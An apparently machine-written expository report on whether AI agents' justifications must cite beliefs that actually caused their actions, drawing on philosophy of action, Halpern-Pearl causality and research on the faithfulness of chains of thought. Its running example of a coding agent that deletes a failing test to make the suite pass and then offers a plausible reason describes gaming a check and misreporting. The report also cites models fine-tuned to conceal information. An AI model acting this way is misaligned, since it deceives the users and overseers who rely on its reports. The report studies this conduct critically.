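# Causal relevance requirements for justifications produced by AI agents

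## Agents, reasons and causes

A causal relevance requirement is a rule that a justification may cite only beliefs that helped cause the action it justifies. Versions of the rule appear in the philosophy of action, in law, in the programming of software agents and in research on the inner workings of neural networks. No single paper or standard defines it. The rule matters now because AI agents act on people's behalf and produce fluent reasons for what they do.

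Suppose someone asks a coding agent to get a project's tests to pass. The agent deletes one failing test and writes that the test was out of date. That may be true, and it may be why the agent deleted the test. But the agent may have deleted it only so that the remaining tests would pass, even if it was also out of date. The user sees the same deletion and the same explanation in both cases.

### How an agent works

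In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Willison (2025) defines a large language model agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A tool is anything the surrounding program can run when the model's output calls for it, such as a web search or a command that edits a file.

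*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The program first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model then produces either a message for the user or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This can go on for hundreds of calls before the model writes a closing message. Codex sends the whole history each time, so the model's only record of its earlier steps is what the prompt contains.

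Many models also write out some reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. The model generates each token from all the text before it, so the chain of thought becomes part of the input to the action and can influence it. However, a sentence in the chain of thought can come before the action without having any causal effect on it.

### Three texts that can serve as a justification

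In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model produces a reasoning item before it requests the command that reads the file, and this item is the most obvious place to look for the agent's reasons. The record holds a readable summary of the reasoning and an encrypted version, so someone who reads the summary is not reading the original reasoning.

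An agent can also give a rationale along with an action. Codex's planning tool, for example, has an optional "explanation" field that the model can fill in whenever it updates its plan. *Follow the Norm* (2026) examined the rationales that models gave alongside their choices, such as whether to tell an IT department the truth about a security issue.

When someone later asks an agent "why did you do that?", the program appends the question to the conversation, and the model writes a reply from that history. In a long session the history may be abridged. Bolin explains that Codex automatically replaces the conversation with a smaller list of items once it passes a set length. The reply is a post-hoc justification, meaning one composed after the decision was settled. It may still be correct, just as a person who rereads an old diary can correctly work out why they moved house.

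*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) urges caution about explanations that models produce on request. Following an earlier argument by Sarkar, it holds that a model generates the explanation by the same process as the answer, with no access to information about that process. Requesting an explanation may also change the decision, so a developer who adds an "explanation" field to find out why an agent acts as it does may make the agent behave slightly differently.

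### Reasons, and causes that are not reasons

Philosophers have developed much of the vocabulary for discussing reasons and causes. *Reasons for Action* (2016), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who hoovers the house early in the morning. The house needs it today and she won't have time later, but the noise will also annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. She may have both considerations in mind and act on only one of them.

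A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, and a motivating reason is one for which the person in fact acts. If a woman will have no time to hoover later, that is a normative reason for her to hoover now. If she knows this but hoovers now only to annoy the neighbour, the lack of time is still a good reason to hoover, but it is not her motivating reason. If irritability after a bad night's sleep also helped cause her to hoover, but she never weighed it as a point in favour of hoovering, it is a cause but not one of her reasons. The encyclopedia treats Othello's jealousy in much the same way. Jealousy moves him to kill Desdemona, but the consideration he acts on is her supposed infidelity.

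If the neighbour knocks and asks her what she thinks she is doing, she will probably answer that she has no time later. That answer is true, but the causal relevance requirement forbids it as a justification.

The rule speaks of beliefs because what a person cites and what moves her are different sorts of thing. She cites a fact about her day. What can make her reach for the hoover is her believing it, and a false belief would do just as well. (Whether reasons are causes at all is a matter of long dispute among philosophers.)

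### Explaining, justifying and sounding right

Explaining an action, in the sense relevant here, means giving information about its causes, while justifying it means showing that it was a good thing to do. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of social science research on explanation, Miller (2018) adopts a definition on which a justification need not aim to describe the actual decision process. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) quote a similar definition as typical of AI research in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*. By that standard, the coding agent justifies deleting the test if it shows that the test was out of date, whatever caused the deletion.

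An explanation can also identify what caused an agent's behaviour without justifying it. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss agents trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with a numerical reward, and complain that such an agent has no real justification to offer beyond "it maximized the reward". That may be a fair account of what caused the behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the behaviour was right.

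Under a causal relevance requirement, a justification keeps its aim but may cite only things that a causal explanation could also cite. This is stricter than ordinary usage in AI, so it needs an argument. Some interests also conflict with the requirement. Miller points out that if an explanation is meant to win a user's trust, a convincing account may serve better than the true cause. Such an account would not help a user who wanted to understand the decision.

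AI researchers draw a related distinction between plausible and faithful explanations, which Jacovi and Goldberg formalised in 2020, according to *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026). An explanation is plausible if people find it satisfying, and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's internal reasoning. In these terms, the hooverer's answer to her neighbour is plausible but unfaithful. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, requires a faithful rationale to have a causal link to the output and contribute to it.

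Researchers use "faithfulness" in more than one sense. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that some use it to mean that an output sticks to the user's input. A summary can be faithful to a document in that sense while revealing nothing about how the model produced it. The sense that matters here is whether an explanation reflects how the model produced its output, and nobody can observe that directly. Researchers instead use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the verdicts can vary across tasks and models. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure produced it.

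Faithfulness also requires more than causal relevance. A justification that cites one minor cause of an act and omits the main one meets the causal relevance requirement, because everything it cites helped cause the act, but it explains the act poorly.

### What a belief is in a machine

In some programs a belief is a piece of data. Belief-desire-intention agents, whose design goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman's work in the 1980s, explicitly store what they take to be true, what they want and what they have committed themselves to doing. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal vocabulary for these agents, designed to answer questions such as which beliefs motivated a given desire, and when and by what process each belief arose. If an agent keeps records in this form, an engineer can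 look up the answers. The links from belief to desire to intention are the valuable part of the record, because an agent may store any number of beliefs that its plans never use.

A neural network has no such list. Its information is in a very large set of numerical weights and in the internal activity they produce while it runs. An observer has to infer what the network believes, and can look for evidence in two places.

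Behaviour is one kind of evidence about an agent's reasons. If the coding agent also removes mentions of the test from the documentation and leaves other failing tests alone, it is acting as though it believes that test is out of date. A model's reports about itself are also behaviour, but they are weaker evidence. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' reports of their own motivation with their performance, their effort and their choices between pairs of tasks, because such reports may not indicate what a model will do.

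The other kind of evidence is internal activity. *Artificial Persons* (2026) cites Templeton and colleagues, who found that internal representations correspond to recognisable concepts and that altering them can change a model's behaviour dramatically. It suggests that if people can tell when a system is not acting from a given reason, they should also be able to tell when it is. That seems right in principle, but a model can represent a concept without believing anything about it. For example, a representation of "outdated" might be active only because the word is in the prompt.

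*Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) argues that explaining a decision by reasons presupposes a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs. It holds that black-box models do not meet this condition, that causal explanations suit them better, and that talking about their reasons risks encouraging people to rely on them too much. *Against Coercion* (2026), however, holds that current language models arguably show some weak responsiveness to reasons. It counts an agent as weakly responsive if there is at least one alternative scenario in which the agent would recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise and would act on it.

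The requirement can be applied without settling this dispute. "Belief" need only mean an internal state that carries the information that the test is out of date and can influence what the agent does. A sceptic about machine beliefs can still ask whether that state helped to produce the deletion.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph shows what affects what. Each point stands for something that could have been otherwise, and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. One of Miller's examples could be drawn with two arrows, one from flipping a switch to current reaching a lamp, and one from the current to the lamp lighting. In a graph for the coding agent, two arrows might lead to the deletion of the test, one from the belief that the test is out of date and one from the belief that deleting it will make the test run succeed. The dispute over the agent's justification is then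 about whether the arrow from the first belief exists.

Observing an agent's behaviour will not establish whether the consideration it cites helped produce its action. In *Follow the Norm*, researchers fine-tuned models towards either breaking or following norms. The norm-breaking version concealed information and justified this by self-interest, while the norm-following version favoured transparency. The rationales changed along with the actions, but the training could have shaped each separately. The two would then change together even if the consideration named in the rationale did nothing to produce the action.

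An intervention avoids this problem by setting one variable to a chosen value and letting the rest of the system respond. A tester could edit the project so that the disputed test is plainly current, keep everything else the same and run the agent again. A counterfactual is the corresponding claim about a single past case, for example that the agent would not have deleted the test if it had believed the test was current. People seem to think this way naturally. Miller describes an experiment in which Gerstenberg and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they judged collisions between balls, and found that their eyes traced the path a ball would have taken without the collision.

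If the agent now repairs the test instead of deleting it, the stated reason was load-bearing, meaning that changing it changed the action. If the agent deletes the test anyway, the stated reason may have been decorative, with no effect on what the agent did. But it may also have caused the original deletion, while a backup cause would have produced the same action without it. In Miller's example, a man's wife unlocks their car with the key just before his remote control would have unlocked it. Without the key, the door would still have ended up unlocked, even though the key unlocked it. A stated reason therefore also counts as load-bearing if changing it would change the action once any backup causes are blocked.

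Randomness also makes testing harder. *From Plausible to Actionable* stresses that the same model, given the same input, can produce different outputs and explanations from one run to the next, so a tester has to compare many runs with many others. But agents have one great advantage over people as test subjects. A tester who has kept the full prompt can restore it to its state just before the act, change one line and see what happens, as often as the budget allows.

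This rule raises three questions. Is it the right rule, given that a good reason for an action remains good whether or not anyone acted on it? Can anyone check that an agent follows it, if the agent's beliefs must themselves be inferred? How well do existing tests distinguish reasons that influenced an action from those that didn't, when other causes could have produced the same action and outputs vary by chance?

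## What the requirement says

A hypothetical loan agent follows a single rule. It declines an application if the applicant's postcode is on a list of flagged areas, or if the applicant has both a low income and high debt. P, I and H stand for the agent's beliefs that the postcode is flagged, that the income is low and that the debt is high. D stands for the decision to decline. Each is 1 if true and 0 if false. The rule is D = P ∨ (I ∧ H), where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and".

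One applicant has a flagged postcode, a low income and modest debt (P = 1, I = 1, H = 0). The agent declines her and writes that her income was too low. She does have a low income, and the agent believed so when it decided. Whether the justification is acceptable depends on how strictly one reads "helped cause". Four readings, from weakest to strongest, are:

- The agent held the belief before it acted.
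- The belief is an ancestor of the act in the agent's causal graph, meaning that a path of arrows leads from the belief to the act.
- The belief was an actual cause of the act, meaning that it contributed on this particular occasion.
- The agent would have acted differently without the belief. In law this is the "but-for" test.

"Low income" passes the two weaker tests and fails the two stronger ones. An arrow runs from I to D because income matters for some applicants, but this applicant's income made no difference. Given her modest debt, the agent would have declined her at any income, and it would have approved her if her postcode had not been on the list.

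Even the weakest reading excludes some justifications. Suppose that after the refusal the agent rereads the file, raises its estimate of her debt and gives "low income and high debt" as its justification. Under the rule, those two facts together are grounds for refusal. But H was 0 when the agent decided, and a belief formed afterwards cannot have contributed to the decision.

Still, having a belief beforehand is a weak requirement, because the belief may play no part in the decision. For example, the agent may have noted that the applicant recently changed jobs, which the rule never uses. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) similarly reports that in a grid world, a simple game played on squares, information relevant to the task could remain available inside a model even when the model acted suboptimally.

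The phrase "helped cause" fits the actual-cause reading best. The but-for test is simpler to run, but it gives the wrong result when an agent has more than one sufficient reason.

### From belief to action, and from belief to statement

A justification involves two causal links, one from the belief to the action and one from the belief to the statement that reports it. The causal relevance requirement, as worded, covers only the link to the action. A loan agent that printed "flagged postcode" under every refusal would be right about the applicant above, because her postcode did cause the refusal. But it would print the same words for someone it had declined over income and debt.

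*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) calls a model's description of its internal state grounded if it causally depends on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A description may be correct but not grounded, as when a model describes itself as a transformer (the standard design for language models) only because its developers trained it to, without inspecting its internal state. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise requires a causal chain from the reported state to the report, and *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts Lindsey's criterion.

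To test for grounding, Lindsey added activity patterns associated with known concepts, such as text in capital letters, to a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. So a model's reports can depend on its internal state, but in those models they did so unreliably, and the reports were about an injected concept rather than reasons for acting.

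Lindsey also requires the influence to stay inside the model, which rules out a model inferring its state from its own output. That condition makes sense for introspection but isn't necessary for a justification. A loan agent that reads its own log and reports that the postcode check failed has given an acceptable justification.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) studied both links together in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, to choose between products on behalf of 100 fictional characters. Each character had randomly generated weights on five attributes, such as the noise and price of a washing machine. In separate conversations, they asked the model to state those weights, which they had never trained it to do. Early in training, its choices followed the intended weights well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reported weights had a correlation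 of only 0.25 with the weights implied by its choices. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

A model's report could be accurate even if it had a separate source from the choice. To test for a shared source, Atkinson and colleagues built 32 pairs of models. Both models in each pair chose equally well, but only one reported accurately. The researchers estimated how much each trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two profiles. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others. This is decent evidence that accurate reports and choices drew partly on the same internal source. The setting is narrow, though, because the reported weights were fixed preferences instilled by training, whereas a justification usually cites beliefs about the case at hand.

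### How a stated reason can stand to an act

A stated reason may be a cause of the act, as the flagged postcode was. It may instead share a hidden cause with the act. For example, a flagged postcode might lead the agent both to decline and to rate the applicant as unreliable, with the rating playing no part in the decision. An auditor who only observes the agent could easily mistake the rating for the reason. A stated reason may also be an effect of the act, like the debt estimate that the agent raised after declining, or be unconnected to it, like the recent change of job.

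*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts written reasoning in a related way, by the causal links between the instruction, the chain of thought and the answer. In a causal chain, the instruction shapes the reasoning, and the reasoning alone determines the answer. In a common-cause structure, the instruction affects both the reasoning and the answer, but the reasoning does not affect the answer. In full connection, both the instruction and the reasoning affect the answer, and in isolation, neither does.

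To test whether a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning, Bao and colleagues corrupted the reasoning in some runs and added a misleading hint to the instruction in others. When GPT-3.5-turbo solved school-level word problems, corrupted reasoning cut its accuracy from 74% to 2%, while the hint had no real effect. This fits a causal chain in which the instruction leads to the reasoning and the reasoning leads to the answer. In long addition, corrupted reasoning barely affected accuracy (78% against 76%), but the hint cut it to 23%. In their terms, the model was explaining an answer there rather than reasoning its way to one.

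The causal structure depends on the task as well as the model. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports a causal chain in two of six tasks for GPT-4 and in five of six for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. These labels depend on whether an effect is statistically significant, and a significant effect can be small. In one task labelled a chain for DeepSeek-R1, corrupting the reasoning produced only 8% of the largest possible drop in accuracy.

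Neither typology includes a category for reasons produced by the act, because the written reasoning always came before the written answer. However, a model's answer may be determined internally before it writes the reasoning.

However, a common cause is not always a fault. If the agent's belief about the postcode produces both the refusal and the sentence "the postcode was flagged", the justification is correct even though the sentence has no effect on the refusal. Atkinson and colleagues were looking for this pattern. The justification is faulty when the shared cause is something other than what the sentence cites. The requirement is that the cited belief caused the act, whether or not the sentence did.

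### The Halpern-Pearl definition of a cause

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a formal definition of actual cause in 2001 and updated it in 2005. Halpern changed it again in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). This report uses the 2015 version, which Halpern and Pass restate and build on in *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025).

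The definition needs a causal model, which consists of variables and equations. Some variables, such as the contents of the application form, get their values from outside the model. Every other variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of others. For the refusal, this equation is D = P ∨ (I ∧ H). An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value. Only variables that depend on that one can then change, so a belief formed after the decision can never count as a cause of the decision.

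Let X be one or more variables with their actual values, and let φ be the outcome. X is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: X and φ both actually occurred.
- AC2: There is a set W of other variables, possibly empty, such that changing X while holding W at its actual values would prevent φ.
- AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets AC2.

AC3 excludes irrelevant events from a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

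AC2 is the main condition. When W is empty, it is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause. Halpern and Pass give a good reason for holding other variables fixed, which may otherwise look arbitrary. An applicant's gender might affect a loan decision both through salary and through how reliable the lender thinks the applicant is. Changing the gender while holding the perceived reliability at its actual value isolates the effect that runs through salary.

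For the applicant with P = 1, I = 1 and H = 0, changing P to 0 turns the refusal into an approval, so the flagged postcode is a cause. Changing I to 0 leaves the refusal in place, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values, so her low income is not a cause.

Halpern discusses a case with the same logical form. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C loads and shoots his own. The 2001 definition counted A's loading as a cause of death because it allowed one to suppose that B had shot and C had not. The 2015 version requires the variables in W to keep their actual values, so A's loading is not a cause.

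### When more than one reason would have been enough

A second applicant has a flagged postcode, a low income and high debt (P = I = H = 1). The agent would still decline him if any one of its three beliefs about him were changed. The but-for test therefore counts none of them as causally relevant, which would leave the agent unable to cite any reason for the refusal, even though it had ample reason to refuse.

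The Halpern-Pearl definition handles this by allowing a cause to have several parts. Changing P and I together reverses the refusal, but changing either alone does not, so P and I together are a cause. P and H together are a cause for the same reason. I and H together are not, because the postcode alone would still produce a refusal. Changing all three would also reverse the decision, but that set isn't a cause because it isn't minimal. So there are two causes, and each belief is part of at least one of them.

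Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of a cause under this version. If the requirement accepts parts of causes, the agent may cite any of the three beliefs to the second applicant. The agent's decision depended on its belief about low income in his case but not in hers, though it applied the same rule to both and believed the same thing about their incomes.

Another definition reaches this result more directly. It counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS), an idea that Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, credits to Wright. The flagged postcode is sufficient by itself, and low income and high debt are sufficient together but not alone, so each of the three is a cause.

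The order of the checks can change which facts count as causes. If the program checks the postcode first and stops when it is on the list, the income-and-debt check never runs for the second applicant. A variable for whether that check produced a refusal therefore has an actual value of 0. If that variable is held at 0 and P is changed to 0, the refusal disappears. The postcode is now a cause by itself, and income and debt are not part of any cause. Halpern applies the same treatment to a standard example in which Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's would have hit it.

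This program declines exactly the same people as one that always runs both checks. An auditor who could vary only the applications could not tell the two programs apart, so would not know whether "low income" was an honest answer.

The table applies the four readings to the examples so far, with both checks running every time.

| Stated reason | Held before the act | Ancestor of the act | Actual cause, or part of one | Act would have differed without it |
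|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debt, estimated after the refusal | No | No | No | No |
| Recent change of job | Yes | No | No | No |
| Low income, first applicant | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Low income, second applicant | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Flagged postcode, first applicant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Beckers presents a variant of the prisoner case in which the 2015 definition seems to fail. In the loan version, a program checks the postcode only when the applicant's debt is not high. The first applicant's debt is modest, so the program checks her postcode and declines her. If her income had been higher and her debt high, the program would have skipped the postcode and approved her, but neither change alone would have led to approval. Under the definition, her low income is therefore part of a cause, although it had nothing to do with the refusal.

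Beckers prefers a stricter form of NESS that avoids this verdict. In the loan version, adding a variable for the outcome of the income-and-debt check also avoids it. Either way, a verdict about causes holds only relative to a model of the agent, and whoever draws up the model should have to defend the choice of variables.

### Measuring how much a belief mattered

The Halpern-Pearl definition gives a yes or a no. Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, developed a graded measure of a belief's causal relevance, made up of three probabilities:

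- Necessity is the probability that the agent would not have acted as it did if an intervention had made the belief statement false.
- Sufficiency is the probability that it would have acted as it did if an intervention had made the statement true.
- Normality is the probability that the statement was true, given what had happened up to that point.

The score is [(1 − normality) × necessity]^a × [normality × sufficiency]^b, where the researchers fit the exponents a and b to data. The formula reflects earlier findings that people prefer to cite unusual causes when several causes were necessary, and usual ones when several were sufficient. If a belief was certain in advance, 1 − normality is zero, so the score is zero.

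They tested the measure on people's descriptions of a player in a puzzle game. The player had to find keys hidden in boxes and open doors to reach a treasure chest. After watching the player move, 41 participants ranked three plausible statements about the player's beliefs by how likely they would be to use each as a description. The instructions did not ask for explanations. If the player walks to box 1, "thinks there is a blue key in box 1" seems a natural description, while "believes box 2 is empty" seems odd even if it is almost certainly true.

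Causal relevance predicted the average rankings with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for the probability that a statement was true and 0.43 for its informativeness to a listener. Truth and informativeness combined had a correlation of 0.68, and adding both to causal relevance increased its correlation only to 0.82. People apparently tend to favour beliefs that produced the behaviour, even when nobody asks them for causes.

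That is encouraging for the requirement, since it suggests that people already expect something like it. But Ying and colleagues fitted the exponents to the same rankings they then used to judge the measure, and they acknowledge that many of their scenarios did not clearly separate causal relevance from the combination of truth and informativeness. The participants were also describing someone else's beliefs, not judging an agent's justification of itself.

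The measure is also a poor guide to a single decision. Suppose that 10% of applicants have flagged postcodes, 30% have low incomes and 20% have high debt, all independently. An observer who knows the rule but not the applicant's file, and sets both exponents to 1, would give the flagged postcode a score of about 0.08 and low income about 0.05. The scores are the same for both applicants, although income contributed to only one of the refusals. If the observer instead holds the other beliefs at their actual values, necessity falls to zero for all three beliefs about the second applicant, and the but-for problem returns. The researchers chose the simpler kind of intervention because the difference hardly mattered in their puzzles, but it would matter a good deal in an audit of individual refusals.

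### Background conditions, absent beliefs and beliefs nobody consulted

The loan agent also believes that each application is genuine. If it believed otherwise, it would send the file to a fraud team instead of refusing the loan. This belief is therefore a but-for cause of every refusal, and the requirement allows the agent to cite it. But "I declined you because your application was genuine" would be an absurd explanation. The usual example of such a cause is oxygen, which every fire needs but people rarely cite when explaining one.

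*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) concludes that equations alone cannot capture people's judgments about causes, and adds a theory of what is normal. The requirement could include such a theory, or it could accept background conditions as causally relevant and rely on common sense to keep them out of justifications. The second option seems better because what counts as normal is debatable, and an agent's developer might well describe a flagged postcode as a normal part of lending.

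Approvals raise a different problem because they can depend on the absence of a belief, whereas the requirement is worded in terms of beliefs. Suppose an applicant with a low income, modest debt and an unlisted postcode gets a loan. The absence of a belief that her debt was high is a but-for cause of the approval. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which deals with agents that store their beliefs explicitly, includes in its explanations both the relevant conditions that held and those that did not. It makes sense for the requirement to include absent beliefs too, provided that they pass the same causal test. The agent should also make clear whether it found the debt to be modest or never checked it.

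Some absences are harder to judge. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned, and the man who drinks it survives. The antidote and the absence of poison together count as a cause of his survival, so the antidote is part of a cause, though most people would say it had nothing to do with his survival. Halpern excludes the antidote on grounds of normality, because a world with poison and no antidote is not at least as normal as the actual one. Accepting parts of causes solves the second applicant's case, but it would also admit the antidote, so some judgment about normality is hard to avoid.

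An agent also has standing beliefs, which it holds without consulting them. When the program stops at the postcode, its stored belief about the second applicant's income is a standing belief that it shouldn't cite. But a standing belief can matter even when the agent isn't thinking about it. A driver who approaches a red light at normal speed probably isn't thinking about whether her brakes work, but she would have slowed down much earlier if she had believed they didn't. A belief's relevance therefore depends on what would have happened if the belief had been different, whether or not the agent attended to it.

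### Citing only causes, and citing enough of them

The causes of an act depend on the agent, but its explanation also depends on who is asking. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, give the example of a man who worked for years in asbestos manufacturing and has lung cancer. Someone who already knows about his job learns nothing from hearing it given as the explanation, but may learn something from hearing how asbestos fibres cause cancer.

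Their formal definition starts from the set of situations that the asker considers possible. In the version that Halpern and Pass give, a candidate explanation must meet the following conditions:

- In every situation the asker considers possible, making the candidate true would bring about the outcome.
- Wherever the candidate and the outcome both hold, at least one element of the candidate is a cause of the outcome or part of one.
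- The candidate contains nothing superfluous.
- The asker considers it possible that the candidate and the outcome are both true.

For the explanation to be worth giving, the asker must also not know it already.

A third applicant's postcode is not on the list, and the agent declines him for low income and high debt. Each belief is a but-for cause of the decision, so the agent may cite either one. If the applicant knows the rule and knows that his income counts as low, "high debt" is a complete explanation for him, and he learns nothing from "low income". A relative who knows the rule but nothing about his finances needs to hear both. Halpern and Pearl make the same point about a forest that burns only because two arsonists each dropped a match. Someone told about only one arsonist would still have to look for the other.

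A rule requiring an agent to cite all the important causes would be separate from the causal relevance requirement, and an agent can follow either one while breaking the other. If it recites the whole file with every refusal, it omits no cause that the file contains, but it breaks the causal relevance requirement by also citing the change of job.

The opposite failure is more worrying. Suppose the agent tells the second applicant, who has all three marks against him, that it declined him for "low income and high debt". Both beliefs were parts of causes, so the requirement is satisfied. If he knew the rule but not how the agent had rated him, the answer also meets the Halpern-Pearl definition of an explanation. But the answer leaves out the postcode, which was reason enough by itself to decline him. He could pay off his debts, apply again from the same address and be declined again.

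## Why a justification should cite causes, and the case against

The philosopher Donald Davidson made the best-known argument for tying reasons to causes in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the opening essay of his collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He argued that giving someone's reason for an action is one way of giving its cause. Many philosophers of the time, influenced by Wittgenstein, held that the two were quite different.

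On his account, a reason for an action consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, such as wanting to do them or feeling obliged to, and a belief that this action is of that kind. One of his examples is a man who exercises, wants to lose weight and thinks exercise will do it. That tells us what the man could have seen in exercising. But he might have gone to the gym only to meet a friend. The argument runs as follows:

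1. A person can have a reason for an action and perform the action, yet not perform it for that reason.
2. So there must be something that turns "he exercised and he wanted to lose weight" into "he exercised because he wanted to lose weight".
3. Causation accounts for this difference, and nothing else accounts for it as well.
4. So the reason for which someone acts is a cause of the action.

Kietzmann (2022), in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, describes this argument as an inference to the best explanation, so it fails if a rival account of "because" does just as well.

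Davidson also answered the objection that wanting to lose weight cannot cause someone to exercise, because causes require laws and no law links the two. He replied that anyone who sees a rock break a window knows what broke it, without knowing a law that predicts which blows break which windows. Similarly, an auditor without a general theory of the network could still establish that a belief led an agent to delete a test.

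The conclusion is about explaining actions, whereas the causal relevance requirement is about justifying them. Connecting the two requires a further premise, that someone who justifies their own action is also telling us why they did it. Davidson comes close to this premise when he writes that a reason's power to justify depends on its power to explain. In his example, your stepping on my toes doesn't justify my stepping on yours unless I believe you did it. But this shows only that I must have the belief, not that the belief must cause my action. The premise is plausible when someone asks an agent "why did you do that?" but much less plausible when they ask "is this proof correct?"

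### Good evidence, believed for another reason

Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, make a parallel argument. Suppose a student knows the evidence that smoking causes cancer but believes that it does only because a film star said so. She has good reasons for her belief, but they aren't the reasons she holds it. Epistemologists call the missing link between her evidence and her belief the basing relation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, philosophers most often analyse it as a kind of causation.

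Schönherr (2022), in *Doxastic justification through dispositions to cause*, quotes a starker case from John Turri. A juror listens carefully throughout a trial and has impeccable evidence that the defendant is guilty, but believes it because a coin came up heads. Her evidence supports her belief, so it has propositional justification, but she doesn't hold it in a justified way, so it lacks doxastic justification.

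The same distinction is useful for actions. If the coding agent's test really was out of date, deleting it may have been justifiable. The causal relevance requirement is about the separate question of whether the agent deleted it in a justified way.

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, applies the basing relation to language models that performed two technical tasks and explained their choices. In compiler optimisation, where the models could observe little of what determined the result, they often acted successfully while misidentifying the mechanism, with a gap of 31 percentage points in favour of action. In hyperparameter tuning (choosing the settings of a training run), where they could observe much more, they tended to diagnose the problem correctly but fail to fix it, with a gap of 30 points in favour of diagnosis. The explanations were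 coherent in both tasks. Chacón Sartori concludes that an artificial agent needs a proper basing relation between explanation and action, as well as coherent and accurate explanations.

The total swing of 61 points has a 95% confidence interval of 33 to 91, so its size is quite uncertain, and the experiment covered only two tasks. Explanations were scored by whether they matched what happened in the task, not by whether they affected the model's choice. The experiment shows that the quality of an explanation and the quality of an action are poor predictors of each other. To test whether the model bases its choice on its diagnosis, one would have to change the diagnosis and see whether the choice changed too.

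### Causing an action in the wrong way

Being a cause isn't enough to make something the reason for an action. Davidson himself showed this in his 1973 essay "Freedom to Act". A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His want and belief caused the fall, and a murderous climber would have acted on the same want and belief, but this climber never chose to let go.

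Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The deviation can also happen outside the agent. In an example Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a gunman misses his victim by a mile, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. Davidson was unsure whether anyone could deal with chains like this one. He was more pessimistic about chains like the climber's, and wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action in order to be the reasons for it.

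An AI agent could easily behave like the climber. Suppose the coding agent concludes that a test is out of date and writes a long note about it. The note pushes the conversation over its length limit, the program condenses the history, and the condensed version leaves out the user's instruction never to delete tests. The agent then deletes the test because it is failing. Without the belief, the agent would not have written the note or deleted the test, so the belief passes even the but-for test. The belief would also be a sensible reason for deleting the test, but it isn't the reason the agent deleted it.

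Beliefs can arise deviantly too. In Alvin Plantinga's example, someone sees Sylvia, gets flustered, spills tea on his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing her caused the belief but is no evidence for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes three attempts to exclude such cases:

- Kevin McCain counts only direct causes. The cost is that a conclusion reached in two steps of reasoning no longer rests on the premises of the first step.
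- Ru Ye requires that the reason cause the belief because the person thinks it supports the belief.
- Turri requires that the causing, taken as a whole, manifest one of the person's cognitive traits, such as a habit of drawing a certain kind of inference.

McCain's version would suit agents poorly because they act on long chains of reasoning, and the starting belief is often the one worth citing. Turri's looks the most promising because a tester can check for a habit. If the coding agent regularly deletes tests it believes are out of date and leaves others alone, an ordinary deletion manifests that habit but the note-writing accident doesn't. Without some such addition, the causal relevance requirement can only rule justifications out, since one that meets it may still give the wrong account of why the agent acted.

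### Accounts of "because" that do without causes

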